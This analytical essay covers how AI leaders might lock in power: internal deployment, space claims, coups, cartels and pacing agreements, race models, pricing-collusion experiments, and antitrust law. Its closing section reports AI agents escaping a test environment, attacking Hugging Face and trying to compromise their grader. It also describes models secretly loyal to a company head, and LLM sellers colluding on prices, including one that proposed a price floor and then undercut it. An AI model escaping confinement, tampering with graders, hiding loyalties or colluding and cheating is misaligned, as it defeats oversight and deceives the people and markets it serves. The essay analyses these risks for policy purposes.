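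### Keeping the best models inside the company

A company that wants to widen its lead has a reason to keep its best models to itself. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) define internal deployment as making an AI system available only within the developer's own organisation. Most models go through this stage before release. Stix and colleagues expect a growing number never to be released, because a system that can do AI research helps its owner get further ahead, and selling access would help rivals too.

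A leading AI company could have AI systems doing the work of millions of researchers, whereas frontier companies now employ thousands of human ones. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day. An AI system uses around 500,000 tokens on a research task that would take a person a working day, so that many tokens would match the daily work of about 20 million researchers. The true figure could be ten times higher or lower, and the calculation assumes that AI systems as good as human experts would cost no more to run than today's, which may well be wrong.

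Public rankings wouldn't show a lead of this kind, because they cover only released models. Under light regulation, governments might miss it too. Chan and colleagues find that existing reporting laws either don't adequately cover the internal use of AI for research or don't specify what companies must report. The White House accord provides for outside auditors, but they report to a committee of the company's board. Stix and colleagues examined more than 20 American and European legal texts, both passed and proposed, and found that the word "deploy" could usually include internal use. In some places, then, regulators may only need to interpret the law broadly to cover internal use.

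However, secrecy costs companies revenue, and they need revenue, or at least the prospect of it, to pay for the next generation of chips. A company that sells only its second-best model will lose customers unless that model still beats everyone else's best. A company with a four-month lead could hold a model back for four months at most before a rival released something equally good.

Secrets also leak when staff change jobs or talk, and when foreign governments spy. A reader's comment on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* argues that leaks would stop once AI systems had replaced the staff, since no human would know anything worth leaking. This is plausible for a fully automated company, but until then thousands of people will know a great deal that is worth leaking.

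### Outgrowing everyone else

A leading country might be able to dominate the world without attacking anyone. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, Davidson asks whether a country could gain a "decisive strategic advantage" through economic growth alone, without breaking any international norms. Bostrom uses this term for an advantage great enough to achieve complete world domination.

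Countries that grow at the same exponential rate keep their relative sizes, just as a constant lag keeps the same ratio between AI companies. After AGI, growth rates might keep rising for a time, which could widen the leading country's relative lead. Forethought concludes that this country could eventually produce more than 99 per cent of world output, but only if it tried hard to do so.

Suppose a country with a quarter of world output grows by 30 per cent a year while everyone else grows by 3 per cent. It would produce half of world output after about five years, but it would need more than 24 years to reach 99 per cent. Throughout that time, it would have to keep its technology from spreading or stay ahead by inventing more. If its growth kept accelerating, it would need much less time.

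A company would probably have to expand into other industries to do the same. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) describes how governments could help. In his scenario, politicians who are desperate for growth and worried about foreign rivals give AI companies their own, looser legal regime. This gives them an advantage in buying other companies, and they gradually absorb much of the energy and logistics industries. Carvalho calls the result an "AI black hole". Favouritism would contribute to it as much as laissez-faire, because other companies would still have to follow the ordinary rules. He presents it as an unlikely extreme, and it depends on frontier AI remaining expensive and hard to copy.

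The time needed to build factories, chips and power stations would slow any of these scenarios, even if companies already had brilliant designs. MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI could drive a century of technological progress in less than ten years. But they expect faster progress where researchers can rely on reasoning or simulation, as in mathematics, than where they need slow experiments, as in drug development.

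Other countries also control things that the leader needs. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill points out that essential parts of the chip supply chain are in Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan. He expects these countries to have substantial bargaining power early in an intelligence explosion, because chip factories and the machines they use take a long time to build. They would have to use that power while the leader still needed them.

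### Claiming resources in space

The leader might also take resources that nobody owns yet. MacAskill argues that a country or company could use a temporary technological lead to claim such resources, and that this could make it permanently richer than everyone else without any fighting. For example, the sun gives off about a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, so a company that captured one millionth of the sun's output would have a thousand times as much energy as the Earth receives from it.

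Other stars matter more in the very long run. In Forethought's essay on path dependence, MacAskill suspects that star systems are easy to defend. If so, whoever arrived first could keep them indefinitely. A first-come, first-served rule would then favour whoever was most powerful when settlement began, and an auction would favour whoever was richest. He estimates that sending small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way, and to the other galaxies within reach, would take only minutes or hours of the sun's energy output. The craft would carry an AGI and tiny robots that could build an industry on arrival.

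According to MacAskill, the United States takes a very permissive view of private companies extracting resources in space, and it isn't clear which private uses would violate the Outer Space Treaty. He suggests rules that would apply only once the space economy reached 1 per cent of the Earth's, or a treaty clause that made claims outside the solar system conditional on international agreement. He thinks such a clause might meet little resistance today because the relevant officials consider rapid expansion into space extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 30 years.

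The officials may well be right. Nobody has built robots that can set up an industry on an asteroid, let alone around another star. A space programme also has to start on Earth, where launch sites are easy to see and destroy, so governments that objected to an attempt to claim the solar system would have time to stop it. The route seems realistic only for someone already far ahead, but it could turn their few years of advantage into a lead that later competition could not undo.

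### Political influence

A company with a short lead can also use it to change the rules, through lobbying or other means. Chan and colleagues suggest that people with secret or privileged access to frontier systems could use them to persuade key decision-makers. An official might find a briefing very convincing without knowing that an unreleased model wrote it after a week of analyzing what persuades her.

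Dependence would give the company more leverage. Carvalho argues that AI companies could launch the equivalent of a national strike by cutting off a country's access to critical applications. In a country without rules on concentration or continuity of service, a government might run its tax office, hospitals and army on one company's models without a plan to replace them.

But a company that cut off one country would give all the others an urgent reason to find a second supplier. If open-weight models remained only a few months behind, the country could use one to restore most services. The threat of a cutoff would be much stronger if progress accelerated, because a model four months old would then be far worse than the newest one.

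Officials can also use AI to check what companies tell them, but this helps only if the AI doesn't come from the company they are checking. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend spreading data centres and chip production among democratic countries and keeping frontier AI available to many parties. Both measures would make it harder for one supplier to dictate terms.

### Seizing the state

The most direct route is a coup. In *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that advanced AI would let a small group, or even one person, take over a country. In their summary, they name leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the most likely plotters, and warn that established democracies would be at risk too.

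Even dictators depend on soldiers to use force and on civil servants to run the government. If a plot needs 100 officers, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of refusing and exposing it, the chance that all of them go along is 0.6 per cent. By contrast, a hundred copies of one AI model would probably all obey or all refuse.

Davidson and colleagues worry about AI systems that obey one leader rather than an institution, and about systems with secret loyalties that are hard to detect. A developer might, for example, train a model to behave normally in a ministry for years while remaining loyal to the head of the company. They also worry that a few senior people could gain sole access to systems with superhuman skill in strategy, weapons development or cyberattack.

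Proposed remedies include rules against misuse, audits for secret loyalties, and sharing frontier systems with several parties. Governments would also set principles for their own use of AI and buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. Under light regulation, most of these measures depend on the goodwill of the people they are meant to restrain; for example, nothing requires a company to stop its chief executive from asking an unreleased model for help with a coup.

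A company attempting a coup would have no army, and the police could enter its data centres or cut off their power. The state's monopoly of force is therefore a strong defence against a company as long as soldiers and police officers are human. This defence weakens if armies replace soldiers with machines, because whoever controls the software would then control those machines. It also does not protect against a head of state who already commands the army.

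Defenders would have AI too. Prosecutors could use it to follow money, and engineers could use it to search other models for hidden loyalties. Chan and colleagues expect attack and defence to keep pace with each other best in purely digital fields such as cybersecurity, where both can move at the speed of AI systems. But if the plotters have a model twenty times better than anyone else's, defenders may not understand what is happening until the takeover is complete. A secret takeover would be much harder if several groups had equally good models.

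### Lock-in escape velocity

Any of these routes could lead to permanent power gradually. A government that is secure for 10 years could use that time to extend its security to 20 years, then 40, and so on. MacAskill calls this lock-in escape velocity.

Suppose each of these stages carries a 10 per cent risk of failure. The government would have a 12 per cent chance of surviving 20 stages, which together last more than 10 million years. A government with a 10 per cent risk in every decade would have almost no chance of lasting a thousand years. If the risk also halved at each stage, from 10 to 5 to 2.5 per cent and so on, the chance of never failing would be 81 per cent. An imperfect ruler could therefore stay in power for a very long time if its periods of security kept getting longer.

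Widespread surveillance could begin for good reasons. Forethought's essay notes that an intelligence explosion might make biological weapons widely accessible, and that surveillance could reduce this danger while also protecting whoever was in power. A government might sincerely intend this surveillance to be temporary, then find that it could identify every opposition organiser.

The early stages might look ordinary. A company could use a lead of a few weeks to win a three-year contract, and the contract could make it essential to the army, which would then protect it from competitors. Each step would need a different kind of success, and most companies would fail at one of them.

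MacAskill's argument is weakest in assuming that whoever holds power can use each stage to secure a longer one before the current stage ends. Few rulers have done this for long, and it could work only if new tools, such as AGI that enforces a constitution, arrived faster than the old ones failed.

Deadlines are one way to keep a temporary lead from becoming lasting power. MacAskill recommends that major new laws and institutions expire unless renewed. This only helps if the people who want renewal can still lose the vote. His example is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite communications network. It started under interim agreements, and its members began to negotiate permanent ones after five years. The temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

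### A state or a company

A state seems more likely than a company to hold locked-in power, though warnings about laissez-faire governance usually concern companies. A state has an army, can tax, and can close a data centre. It can also combine resources that companies keep separate, whereas no company could order its rivals to hand over their chips. MacAskill estimates that pooling the existing computing power of several companies would quickly give the largest training runs about three times as much.

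MacAskill argues that if an intelligence explosion is rapid and lasts long enough, the project that controls superintelligence could become something like a world government without anyone planning it. Someone has to decide whom the system obeys, and the obvious choice is the project's governing board. The board might hand power back to elected politicians, but that would also be its decision. A private company could gain this power only if the government missed what was happening or acted too late. Light regulation, especially the lack of reporting on internal models, makes both more likely.

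The government might also take over the company or partner with it. Carvalho expects security concerns to draw the largest AI companies into the security state, and recalls that Henry Ford's factories switched from cars to bombers in the Second World War. A small group of officials and executives who need each other could then hold power. The group could exempt itself from competition law and might use AI to influence elections, so neither would be a very effective check on it.

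A state with strong powers over AI is better able to stop a company from locking in its lead, but an aspiring autocrat would want the same powers. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed rule could allow a government to slow research at every company except one it favours. MacAskill adds that even a democracy could become autocratic once it no longer needed its citizens as workers or soldiers. He would prefer superintelligence to come from a project shared by several countries, or from one country that distributes power widely among its own institutions and companies.

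For now, the US government depends on companies for frontier models, and the companies depend on the government for permission to export them. Each can still refuse the other something it needs. That would change if the government took over a frontier developer, or if it came to rely so heavily on one company's models that it could no longer risk switching them off.

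## Why unregulated rivals might coordinate

A frontier AI company can make its position last by coordinating with its rivals instead of defeating them. One form of coordination is a cartel, an agreement among competitors to restrict output, innovation or price competition for their own gain. Another is a pacing agreement, which may be good for everyone. Both are vulnerable to cheating, because each member gains by breaking the agreement while the others comply.

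### Forms of coordination

Companies can coordinate in at least five ways:

- Tacit restraint. Companies hold back without talking to each other, because each expects the others to retaliate if it doesn't.
- Explicit agreement. Companies promise each other something, such as not to start a larger training run before a certain date.
- Shared standards. Companies settle on common ways of building or testing, as the signatories of the White House accord plan to do through the Frontier Model Forum. A standard can restrict competition without mentioning it. If every new model has to pass a three-month test, nobody can release one sooner.
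- Mergers and cross-investment. Two merged companies no longer compete, and a partial stake has a weaker effect of the same kind. If a company owns 15 per cent of a rival, every $100 of profit that it takes from the rival costs it $15.
- Coordination by AI agents. Companies let AI systems make decisions such as setting prices, and the systems learn to restrain each other without instructions to do so.

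A merger is the most durable form of coordination, since an owner of two companies has no reason to make them undercut each other. Explicit agreements are weaker than they look. Courts generally won't enforce a promise between competitors not to compete, so members have to keep it out of self-interest, as they would with tacit restraint. Coordination by AI agents is probably the hardest to detect, because it may leave no record of executives talking to each other.

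### Reasons to hold back together

If the state doesn't make anyone slow down, a company that wants to slow down must either do it alone or persuade its rivals to join. The best model has typically kept its position for about seven weeks, so a company that stopped alone for three months of safety work would probably fall behind, and many customers choosing a supplier in those months would go elsewhere. If every company stopped for three months, their ranking would stay the same. A company might therefore prefer a joint pause to no pause, and no pause to pausing alone.

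Companies also suffer from each other's accidents. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, American utilities set up a body to inspect one another's plants, since another accident anywhere could have turned the public against all of them. Suppose a serious AI accident would cost each of four companies $10 billion, whoever caused it. Each company can cut its own chance of causing one by a percentage point, at a cost of $200 million. This saves the company only $100 million on average, so no company will do it alone. But if all four do it, each saves an average of $400 million, twice what it pays.

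Companies may also agree on their own rules to forestall regulation. The American video game industry introduced age ratings in 1994, after senators threatened to impose a system. AI companies have a similar reason to write standards before a legislature does, and those standards may become the starting point for any later law. But this incentive depends on the fear of legislation, so companies have less reason to restrain themselves where laissez-faire is politically secure.

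Finally, companies may prefer a sure share to a gamble on winning everything. Suppose four equal companies compete for a prize of 100 that only one can win. Each has a 25 per cent chance, so the gamble is worth 25 on average, the same as an equal share. But most people value a second million less than the first. If a company values an amount x at √x, it values racing at 0.25 × √100 = 2.5 and a sure 25 at √25 = 5. It would accept any sure share above 6.25, because √6.25 = 2.5. All four would therefore prefer an equal split even if the deal destroyed almost three-quarters of the prize.

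The prospect of lock-in makes this reason much stronger, because if the first winner keeps everything, the losers have no later contest to enter. In an ordinary market, a company that loses one contest can enter the next, and its luck tends to even out over many contests.

Not every company will prefer the share to the gamble. Large investors spread their money over many companies and may care only about the average payoff, which is the same for both. Overconfidence then prevents a deal, because if each of the four companies believes it has a 40 per cent chance of winning, each will demand at least 40 of the 100 available. With the square-root values, a company would prefer racing only if it put its chances above 50 per cent. A founder who mainly wants to be first may not accept any share.

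### When an agreement can hold

Companies that want an agreement may still fail to keep it, because each can gain by breaking it. Economists study this problem with repeated games, in which the same companies face the same choice again and again.

Suppose n equal companies sell the same product and together earn a profit of 1 per period if they all keep the price high. A company that slightly undercuts the others takes the whole market for one period. The others then cut their prices too, and nobody makes a profit again. How much those lost future profits matter to a company depends on its discount factor δ, the value today of one unit of profit in the next period. With a discount factor of 0.9, a dollar next period is worth 90 cents now.

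If a company cooperates, it earns 1/n in every period, which is worth

(1/n)(1 + δ + δ² + …) = (1/n) / (1 − δ)

If it cheats, it earns 1 now and nothing later. Cooperation is at least as good when

δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

To sustain cooperation, two companies need a discount factor of at least 0.5, four need 0.75, and ten need 0.9. Cooperation is harder with more companies because each has a smaller share to lose and more to take from the others.

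Now suppose that in each period there is some chance that one company wins outright and the shared market ends. A company then counts on future shared profits only if the market survives, so the discount factor is multiplied by the chance of survival:

| Chance per period that someone wins outright | Effective discount factor | Most companies that can hold together |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 | 10 |
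| 10% | 0.81 | 5 |
| 30% | 0.63 | 2 |

Above about 44 per cent, not even two companies can keep coordinating. So the expectation of lock-in makes companies more eager to coordinate but less able to. A company has a lot to lose from a price war if it expects to own a quarter of a market for decades, but not if it expects the contest to be over within two years.

The figures in the table hold only if cheating doesn't affect who wins outright. In a contest over AI capability it probably would, and this makes agreements much more fragile. With two companies and a 10 per cent chance of an outright win, cooperating is worth about 2.6 and cheating 1. But if the prize is worth 100 periods of the shared profit, a secret training run that raised the cheater's chance of winning by two percentage points would add 2 to the value of cheating, making it worth more than cooperating.

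A known end date undermines cooperation even more than an uncertain one. If everyone knew the contest would end in December, nobody would have a reason to cooperate that month, since there would be no later profit to protect. Nobody would then have a reason to cooperate in November either, and so on back to the present.

Coordination is also harder when companies differ. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends a model of this kind to two sellers with unequal patience or unequal access to market data. The less patient seller is more tempted to cheat, and a seller that can't see its rival's prices can't credibly threaten to punish a price cut. In the simpler game above, a company with discount factor δ needs a share of at least 1 − δ to keep cooperating. A company with a discount factor of 0.9 needs 10 per cent, but a start-up with a discount factor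 of 0.6, because it may run out of money, needs 40 per cent. A larger rival may not want to give up that much.

### A race in which safety slows a team down

The repeated game leaves out the danger of the product. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model a single race to build a very powerful AI, in which a team can get ahead by neglecting safety. They assume the following:

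1. Each of n teams has a capability c, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and µ.
2. Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
3. The team with the highest c − s finishes first, so precautions cost speed.
4. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.
5. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e. The number e stands for enmity. At 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

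The race depends mostly on skill when µ is high, but a team can gain a lot by taking risks when µ is low. The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which no team would benefit from changing its choice alone.

In the simplest case, nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and beating a successful rival is worth s × e to it. On the other hand, the team might have won anyway, with probability 1/n, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster. These effects balance when

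s = µ / (e × n)

or at complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. The risk of disaster is 1 − s. Adding teams raises it because a team's recklessness hurts the team itself only if it wins. With five teams instead of two, each is less likely to win, but it gains as much speed as before from skipping a test.

Information changes the result as well. With µ = 2 and e = 1, the formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derive give these risks of disaster:

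| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No team's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak has little chance of winning safely, so it takes more risks. When every team knows the others' capabilities, how careful the leader can be depends on the size of its lead. If the lead is small, the leader has to cut its precautions until the second team no longer finds it worthwhile to take even greater risks. A large lead lets it stay careful.

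More teams or more information can sometimes make the race safer. If µ is 10 and teams know only their own capability, the risk is 1.3 per cent with two teams and 0.5 per cent with five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others. When both µ and enmity are low, teams that know everyone's capability can be safer than teams that know only their own. Lower enmity always reduces the risk. If e falls from 1 to 0.5, the risk with five teams and no information falls from 60 to 20 per cent.

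The model describes AI companies only roughly, so the direction of its results is more credible than the percentages. A real company that comes second usually stays in business, and some safety work makes a product better, because customers don't want an AI that deletes their files. The teams in the model also know exactly how dangerous their choices are, but real companies disagree about this, and the one that worries least has the most reason to hurry.

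### What verification changes

Armstrong and colleagues do not include inspectors in their race model, and mention only that friendlier teams could merge or make agreements to move away from the equilibrium. But their assumptions can be used to work out how valuable an agreement would be and why compliance would need to be checked.

When the five teams know nothing about anyone's capability, with µ = 2 and e = 1, each chooses a safety level of 0.4. Each has a one in five chance of winning, so its expected value is 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08. If all five chose complete safety instead, each would have the same chance of winning, but its expected value would rise to 0.2. Every team would be better off, and the risk of disaster would fall from 60 per cent to zero.

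But if the teams agree to this and nobody checks, a team does best by secretly cutting its safety to 0.7. That raises its chance of winning from 20 to 35 per cent and its expected value to 0.35 × 0.7 = 0.245. Every team can work this out, so each will suspect the others and want to cheat first.

Now let an inspector catch a cheater with probability q, early enough for everyone to return to the race. A cheater that is caught ends up with 0.08 instead of 0.245. Complying is better than cheating when

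0.245(1 − q) + 0.08q < 0.2

which requires q to be above about 27 per cent. The inspector doesn't have to be very good, then, but must work fast, since exposing a cheater after it has finished the race would achieve nothing.

Speed also matters in the repeated game, where a period is the time rivals need to notice cheating and respond. Suppose rivals take a year in the bottom row of the table, where only two companies could sustain coordination. If they needed only a month, the effective discount factor would be about 0.96 per period, and as many as 26 companies could sustain it. Faster detection could therefore offset a high chance of lock-in, as long as a month's head start didn't decide the contest.

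Verification can increase risk in the race model, because inspectors may reveal how capable each team is. With two teams, that knowledge alone raised the risk from zero to 42 per cent. An outside inspector could reduce this problem by publishing only whether a company had met the agreed standard. The auditors under the White House accord report to a committee of the company's own board, so rivals might never learn of a breach. This lets a company check its own safety, but it is not enough for a company that will slow down only if others do.

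### Pricing programs that learn to collude

Economists have tested whether software can learn this kind of restraint by itself. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues had simple programs set prices against each other in a simulated market. The programs learned by trial and error, using a method called Q-learning. Each program kept a table of the estimated long-run profit from each price in each situation, and updated one entry after every round. At first it chose prices at random, and later it mostly chose the price with the highest estimate.

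In the main experiment, two programs chose among 15 prices and remembered only the prices from the previous round. They couldn't communicate, and nobody told them to collude. Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each setting and usually stopped a session when neither program had changed its strategy for 100,000 rounds. They measured the result by the profit gain:

Δ = (π − πN) / (πM − πN)

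where π is the average profit per firm, πN the profit under ordinary competition and πM the profit if one monopolist set both prices. A gain of 0 means full competition and a gain of 1 means a perfect cartel. Depending on how fast the programs learned and how much they experimented, the gain was between 70 and 90 per cent.

High prices can also come from programs that have failed to learn how to compete. To rule this out, the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single round. The other program cut its price in response, and prices usually returned to their old level after five to seven rounds. In more than 95 per cent of cases, the program that cut first lost more from this punishment than it had gained. The programs had thus learned a milder version of the threat in the repeated game, in which the punishment is temporary.

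The results mostly followed the theory. The profit gain was 85 per cent with two programs, 64 per cent with three and 56 per cent with four. When the researchers lowered the discount factor to 0.35, the gain dropped to 16 per cent, most of which may only reflect the limited choice of prices. A competitor that entered and left the market at random reduced the gain to less than 60 per cent. Unequal costs made less difference. The gain was still 71 per cent when one firm's costs were a quarter of the other's. It fell because the programs settled on prices that favoured the less efficient firm, which reduced the total profit.

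But the programs learned very slowly. In one typical setting, they needed about 850,000 rounds to settle down, which would take more than 2,300 years for a shop that changed its prices once a day.

### Language models as sellers

Language models don't need this training, because the text they were trained on already covers a lot about business. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two agents based on OpenAI's GPT-4 in a market much like the one in the Q-learning study. Each agent received the prices of the last 100 rounds and its own sales and profits, and could leave notes for itself. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit and didn't mention collusion. The agents could communicate only through their prices.

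The researchers tried two sets of instructions, with 21 runs of 300 rounds each. Both led to prices well above the competitive level of 1.47. In one set, they pointed out that undercutting the competitor usually increases sales, and the average price near the end was 1.69. In the other, they repeated that profit was the main goal, and prices were even higher, sometimes above the monopoly price of 1.92, with profits close to those of a monopoly. A shopkeeper could easily write either version without thinking about competitors.

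The agents' notes seemed to express concern about price wars. To test whether this concern affected prices, Fish and colleagues went back to earlier rounds, replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and had it set its price again. Prices rose by about 5 per cent of the monopoly markup. Sentences about undercutting the competitor lowered prices by a similar amount.

In February 2026 the researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, using only the instructions that had produced the higher prices. The average price was 1.79, and profits were about 43 per cent of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level. GPT-4 had come close to monopoly profits with the same instructions, so the tendency has persisted through two years of progress but hasn't obviously become stronger.

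Keppo and colleagues used the open model DeepSeek-R1 to find out what breaks such collusion. They made agents patient or short-sighted by telling them to maximise profit over longer or shorter periods:

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with more market data than the other | 7% |
| One patient agent, one Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
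| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Two short-sighted agents charged roughly the competitive price. These results fit the theory fairly well, except that three sellers also charged high prices, though they took longer to coordinate than two. Differences in model size hardly mattered. When a larger model was paired with a smaller one, the larger led, the smaller followed, and prices stayed 21 per cent above the competitive level. A gap in capability between two companies' systems may therefore not prevent coordination.

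However, it is not easy to control agents' patience through instructions. Fish and colleagues told their agents that earlier profit is always better than later profit, which should have weakened collusion. But the average price barely changed, and the agents wrote about price wars more often than before.

How a company uses a model can matter as much as which model it uses. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied a harsher market, in which the products are identical and the cheapest seller gets every customer. Most ordinary learning programs end up near the competitive price in such a market. Language models that set a price each round and saw the full price history kept prices high. When models instead received a summary and issued a new range of prices only every 25 or 50 rounds, they competed and prices fell. In some markets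 that mixed the two set-ups, one model set a high price and the other stayed just below it, so both charged more than cost.

Agents can also collude by dividing a market among themselves, without fixing a price. Language-model agents that sold several goods did this in the 2024 study *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*. AI companies could do something similar if one concentrated on programmers and another on consumers.

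When agents can talk, they make explicit deals and break them. The testing company Andon Labs had three models run competing vending machines for a simulated year and let them email each other under pseudonyms, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). The models paid $1.50 for a drink, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15. After the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14, according to a TechCrunch report that Reece (2026) quotes. If every customer had bought from the cheapest of the three machines, this would have reduced its margin by a cent per drink but almost tripled its profit. This is one episode in a simulation, but it shows that a model that can propose a cartel can also recognize the gain from cheating on it.

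Real markets also provide some evidence. In a study of German petrol stations cited by Keppo and colleagues, Assad and others found that pricing software raised margins only where all the local competitors used it.

### From prices to the pace of AI development

These experiments apply best to the prices that AI companies charge for access to their models. The market has few large sellers, the list prices are public, and a company could let an agent adjust them every day. Language models kept prices high under similar conditions, although real customers also haggle, switch providers and sign long contracts.

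AI companies would find it harder to coordinate on the pace of development than on prices. They can see each other's prices at once, but may not learn of a rival's secret training run for months. They also release models far less often than shops change prices. At one release every seven weeks, 300 rounds of trial and error would take about 40 years, so companies couldn't discover restraint that way. They would have to reason their way to it or make an agreement. Some began to discuss an agreement openly in 2026, although competition law may limit what they can agree on.

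Punishment also works less well in AI development than in pricing. Sellers can raise their prices again after a price war, but an AI company keeps what it discovered during a sprint. Its rivals could retaliate only by speeding up too, which would increase the danger to themselves. Agreements on AI are fragile because one company could win the whole market forever, which no seller in the pricing experiments could do.

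Companies might therefore coordinate on prices but not on safety. Higher prices wouldn't slow AI development, and might speed it up if the companies spent the extra profit on chips. Open-weight models would limit how far prices could rise, because a customer who can accept a model a few months behind the best doesn't have to pay what the leading companies charge.

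## Safety agreements and cartels among AI companies

If the leading AI companies agreed to slow down, they might be protecting the public from dangerous models or themselves from competition, and the wording of the agreement could be the same in either case. Suppose four companies each spend $20 billion a year on new models, mostly to keep up with one another. If all four halve their spending, each saves $10 billion and none loses customers to the others, so they would gain even if the models posed no danger.

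A slowdown that raises AI companies' profits isn't necessarily a cartel, because the public also gains from it if the models are dangerous. Sincere worry about safety doesn't rule out a cartel, since an executive can fear AI and still enjoy the extra profit. Telling a safety agreement from a cartel requires looking at what the companies agree to and who enforces it.

### What the Sherman Act forbids

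Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, the main American law against cartels, prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Almost every contract restrains trade a little, so courts apply the law only to unreasonable restraints. They decide what is unreasonable in two ways:

- Some agreements are illegal per se, meaning that courts condemn them outright without asking about their effects. These include agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output.
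- Courts weigh most other agreements under the "rule of reason". They ask how much an agreement harms competition, how much it helps, and whether the companies could have got the same benefits with a milder restriction.

Holland & Knight, a law firm, warns that a court could treat a pacing agreement as a restriction of output, in which case even a compelling safety argument probably wouldn't make it legal. Companies that fund safety research together but set their own timetables face much less legal risk than companies that agree to slow down together.

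Even the rule of reason may not protect a safety agreement among AI companies. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, whose code of ethics barred members from competing on price. The society argued that engineers who bid low would cut corners and endanger the public. The Court answered that the Sherman Act does not allow a defence that competition is itself unreasonable. AI companies would have a stronger case if they argued that their agreement helps competition, for example because hospitals will buy more AI once they can trust it. That argument is plausible for an agreement on common safety tests, but weak for an agreement to keep better models off the market.

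Courts have some reason to be strict. In 1969 the Justice Department sued American carmakers over a joint programme on smog-reducing equipment. The carmakers had presented the programme as cooperation for the public good, but the department alleged that they used it to delay the equipment. The carmakers settled before trial. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required.

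The carmakers held back a technology that reduced harm, whereas AI may cause harm. But the same AI model can help a criminal find a weakness in a bank's software and help the bank repair it, so a pacing agreement that slows AI may do harm as well as good.

Antitrust law generally doesn't apply to lobbying, so competitors can ask the government for a law that slows all of them down. But they can't impose the slowdown themselves while they wait for the law. In 1990 the Supreme Court ruled against a group of lawyers in Washington who had together refused to defend poor clients until the city raised the lawyers' fees, although many people thought the fees were too low.

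A company faces the least antitrust risk if it slows down alone, even if it hopes that its rivals will follow. But this kind of slowdown is also the least likely to last, because mutual restraint tends to collapse if companies can't check on each other, and the contacts that would let them check are also evidence of an agreement.

### Partial shelters

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1984 requires courts to apply the rule of reason to joint research, joint production and the work of standards bodies. Groups that notify the government also pay only actual damages if they lose a lawsuit, instead of triple damages. Holland & Knight calls the protection partial. The act excludes most agreements that restrict members' own separate research, and a pacing agreement consists mainly of such restrictions. It protects a standards body only if its procedures are open, balanced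 and subject to appeal, and it doesn't protect the companies that take part in the body's work.

A company can also describe its plan to the Justice Department and ask whether the department would sue. The department's reply is called a business review letter. A favourable letter is reassuring, but the department can later change its position, and states and private plaintiffs can still sue.

In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said that companies could generally share technical information about cyber threats without breaking antitrust law. A legal analysis on Mondaq describes this as a useful model for AI companies that want to warn each other about vulnerabilities, incidents or misuse. It is less useful for talks about release dates, training budgets or the speed of development, which a pacing agreement would have to cover. The agencies could issue broader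 guidance, and one proposal in Lawfare is that they announce they will judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason.

Section 708 of the Defense Production Act also sets a precedent for much stronger protection. It lets the government sponsor agreements between competitors for national defence and gives the participants a defence against antitrust suits. Officials chair the drafting meetings and keep a full transcript, and each agreement expires after five years unless the government extends it. In 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used Section 708 to let medical suppliers coordinate during the pandemic. Congress wrote the law mainly to keep supplies flowing, so it isn't clear that it could cover an agreement to hold something back.

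### The employees' letter and Amodei's three steps

In July 2026, employees and leaders of rival AI companies published a joint letter about the pace of development. The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, counted more than 1,100 signatories, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. They argued that companies might be close to automating AI research, that progress could then outrun people's ability to control the results, and that competition kept any one company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for setting a deliberate pace. The request was legally cautious because it was addressed to a government and committed no company to anything.

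The same month, about 1,200 AI agents escaped the closed environment where OpenAI was testing them. Hundreds of them attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to compromise the program grading their work.

Amodei cited this incident in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which he published on 12 September. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet. His other reason for slowing down was that AI had begun to speed up its own development. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Now, he argued, an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps:

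1. Embedded evaluators. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access that employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
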